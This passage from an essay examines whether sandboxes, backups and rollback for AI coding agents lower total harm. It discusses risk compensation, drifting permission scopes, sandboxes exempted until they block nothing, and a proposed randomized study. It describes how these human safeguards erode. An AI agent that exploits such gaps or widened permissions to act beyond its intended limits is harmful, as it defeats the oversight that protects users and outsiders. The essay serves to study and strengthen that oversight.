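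Some economists would expect a team to use up the benefits of a safety tool by taking more risks. Peltzman (1975) made this argument about cars in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. Drivers want to arrive quickly as well as safely, and a seat belt makes a crash less harmful, so they have less reason to drive slowly. Trading some of the added safety for speed in this way is called risk compensation, and it can be a reasonable choice.

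Safety studies had suggested that annual road deaths in the United States would be 20% higher without the equipment that regulators had required since the 1960s. Peltzman used death rates from before regulation to project later rates, then compared the projections with the actual rates. He concluded that drivers' behaviour had offset almost all of the benefit. His data over time showed fewer deaths among people in cars but more among pedestrians, so some of the risk had moved to people the equipment didn't protect. His comparison between states didn't show this shift.

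Later studies mostly found smaller effects, which varied by device. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that the laws reduced deaths, with no significant evidence of more careless driving. But *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers traded the extra safety for faster trips. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support the idea that helmets make people take more risks, three were mixed, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory.

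*Risky business* (Hedlund, 2000) suggests why the results vary. People are more likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour and they are free to do so. All four conditions apply to an agent's sandbox. The operator notices it because the prompts stop, can get more done by delegating more, and usually decides how much to delegate. A backup that runs unnoticed doesn't meet the first of these conditions. Railway kept disaster backups that Crane didn't know about, so they can't have made him bolder, but they may have saved his data.

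There is some direct evidence that operators become less vigilant when safeguards are in place. Three of the 18 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention to permission requests in a controlled environment and relied on the sandbox. In the accompanying survey, 55.1% of respondents were more likely to grant a permission when safeguards limited risky actions. One wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay attention all the time.

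Operators can reasonably check less inside a sandbox, because saving attention is one of the reasons to have one. This becomes a mistake if the sandbox has a gap, or if operators carry the habit over to work the sandbox doesn't cover. One interviewee was more cautious outside a controlled environment, as supporters of sandboxes would hope. But Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more freedom were no more likely to use safeguards.

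A simple calculation shows how much compensation would cancel the benefit. Suppose a team gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year and the agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of them. The team catches half of these in time, and each missed mistake costs $10,000. A sandbox and good backups then reduce that cost to $2,000.

| | Tasks | Mistakes caught in time | Total harm per year | Harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
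| No safety tools | 1,000 | 50% | $50,000 | $50 |
| Tools, with no change in behaviour | 1,000 | 50% | $10,000 | $10 |
| Tools, with more delegation and less checking | 2,000 | 20% | $32,000 | $16 |
| The same, but 500 tasks affect systems that the tools don't protect | 2,000 | 20% | $64,000 | $32 |

In the third row, the team delegates twice as much and checks far less, but still suffers less harm than it did without the tools. Total harm rises above the original $50,000 only in the last row, where the team also gives the agent work that the tools don't cover, such as sending emails or changing the live database. So the main danger is that good results in the sandbox will lead people to use the agent outside it, not that they will check its work less inside it.

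Permission settings can make this more likely. Wang and colleagues point out that clicking "always allow" and approving actions for a whole session steadily widen an agent's limits, while no product has a systematic way to narrow them again. A developer who grants access to one more folder each week will have given the agent very wide access by the end of the year, without ever deciding to.

Harm per task also fell in every row compared with having no tools, so a team that tracked only harm per task would think it had become safer even as total harm rose. Some of that harm may fall on people outside the team, as it did on the pedestrians in Peltzman's study. The car rental firms that used PocketOS got little from its agent's speed but had to rebuild their bookings when the agent failed.

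### Losing the skill to intervene

Safety tools might also make people worse at handling the failures the tools don't stop. A developer who can always return to a checkpoint has less reason to work out what went wrong, and so gets less practice at repairing a database by hand. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators, and Wu and colleagues conclude from it that being able to see and undo what an agent does matters more as agents improve. This is sensible, but undoing things also takes practice. A team that hasn't restored its live database for two years may find that the backup is incomplete or that the only person who knew the procedure has left.

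The evidence so far is more about AI in general than about safety tools. Skill loss was one of the themes in the Google engineers' comments. One engineer said that working with AI in an unfamiliar area was sometimes like "the blind leading the blind". Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well. Neither source measured whether experienced developers got worse at handling an emergency.

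Rehearsal is the obvious remedy, and it would also produce better evidence. Google's reliability engineers act out past outages with new colleagues, who must work out how to respond. A team that uses agents could restore a copy of its database by hand every three months and record how long it took and what went wrong. If the time keeps growing, the team is losing the ability to recover, even if the sandbox works well. Baolin and Harvey recommend that developers sometimes write complex parts of a system by hand so that they understand how it works.

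### Why a good tool can have no effect

Surgical checklists show how much a safety tool depends on the people who adopt it. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced it at eight hospitals in eight countries (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues later studied the effects of adopting checklists at 101 hospitals in Ontario (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014).

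| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Deaths fell by nearly half in the first study's eight hospitals. The small falls in Ontario could have been due to chance. Ontario's margin of error runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so checklists may have prevented some deaths there, but the improvement was not as large as in the eight hospitals.

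The hospitals adopted the checklist in very different ways. In the first study, local teams introduced it to their colleagues. Researchers recorded whether staff carried out six basic safety steps, and the share of operations in which staff completed all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. In Ontario, the provincial government made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist. They reported very high rates, but a nurse can tick every box without anyone else in the room stopping to listen. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), that the checklist probably failed there because staff weren't really using it.

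That explanation is plausible but unproven. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and neither study had a control group. A study at a Dutch hospital by van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) gives Leape some support. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that those whose checklists were fully completed had 56% lower odds of death than those treated before the checklist was introduced, but partial completion was not linked to lower odds. This isn't conclusive either, because staff may skip items in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

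Safety tools for agents can fail in the same way. A manager can order every team to use a sandbox and then report that every team has one, even though some developers have added exceptions until it no longer blocks anything they want to do. Many Claude Code users have similarly written rules that allow almost any command. Adoption figures also include backups that nobody has restored and logs that nobody reads. A company that wants to know whether its tools work should count, for example, the backups it restored successfully last month.

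### Who reports a mistake?

A log can record that an agent deleted a table, but often only a person can tell colleagues that the table mattered. Whether people speak up depends partly on what they expect to happen to them if they do. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, uses the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can take risks such as admitting an error or asking for help.

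Edmondson came to the idea while comparing medication errors in eight hospital units for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected the better teams to make fewer errors, but the units with better leadership and working relationships had higher rates of detected errors. Her explanation was that their nurses were more willing to report mistakes, not that they made more of them. Eight units is a small sample, but the result shows why a count of reported errors can be misleading, since a team that becomes more open about its mistakes may appear to become more dangerous.

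In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did more of this tended to perform better. These are correlations, so success may also make people feel safe.

Many developers who use agents have reason to keep quiet about faults in code they approved. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 50% agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 46% worried that others would hold them responsible for such code. A developer who reports a fault in such code also has to admit approving it carelessly.

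Quick recovery could make developers more or less likely to report an agent's mistakes. A developer who lost ten minutes has less to fear than one who lost the company's data, and so may be more willing to mention the mistake. But that developer can also restore the data and tell nobody, and the agent may then make the same mistake the next day for a colleague whose system has no backup. Teams can avoid this by having the software record every rollback automatically and by reviewing those records together, without blame. Otherwise they may miss the small failures that would have warned them of a large one.

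### A study of total harm

To find out whether safety tools reduce total harm, researchers would have to let people change how they work in response to the tools and count all the harm that follows. They could recruit 300 software teams that already use agents and randomly assign them to three groups for a year. The first group would keep its existing tools. The second would get a sandbox, tested backups, rollback and an automatic log, and could delegate as it liked. The third would get the same tools as the second but would have to delegate the same kinds and number of tasks as before, and do the same amount of checking.

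The researchers should assign whole teams to groups, rather than individuals, because colleagues share rules and backups. They should then compare the groups as originally assigned, including teams that ignored the new tools. Comparing only the teams that used the tools well would bring back the difference between adopters and everyone else that makes the 25% figure hard to interpret.

If *H*₀ is the total harm in the group with its existing tools, *H*₁ the harm in the group with new tools and fixed delegation, and *H*₂ the harm in the group with new tools and free delegation, the share of the benefit that people use up is

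$$\text{offset} = \frac{H_2 - H_1}{H_0 - H_1}$$

Peltzman estimated that the offset for cars was close to 100%. In the table of invented figures, the offset is 55% in the third row and 135% in the last, where the team would have suffered less harm without the tools.

The researchers couldn't rely on teams to report their own failures, because the tools might change how much people report. They would have to check each team's live data regularly against protected copies. They could also plant a few harmless faults to see how many each group finds. Their measure of harm should include the time people spend on repairs and, listed separately, the harm to customers and other outsiders. They should also record useful work, such as the number of repairs that still hold after three months, because a team might reasonably accept slightly more harm if it got twice as much work done. The study should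 last at least a year, to outlast the early dip that DORA describes and any extra care people take while a tool is new.

Even a study of 300 teams would be too small to measure the rarest losses. Suppose 2% of teams without the tools permanently lose important data each year, and the tools halve that rate. By a standard formula, a comparison of two equal groups would need about 65 such losses to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The average rate across both groups would be 1.5% a year, so the study would have to follow more than 4,000 teams for a year. Only the companies that make widely used agents could run a study of that size. Anthropic could have started one when it made auto mode the default, by switching over randomly chosen customers a few months before the rest.

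A smaller study could still learn something about these losses by counting near misses, meaning commands that would have destroyed data the team couldn't restore. Every month, specialists who didn't know which group a team belonged to could examine a sample of its agents' commands and run the riskiest on a copy of the system. If the teams that were free to delegate had fewer small accidents but more near misses, their tools would have made everyday work safer while making a disaster more likely.
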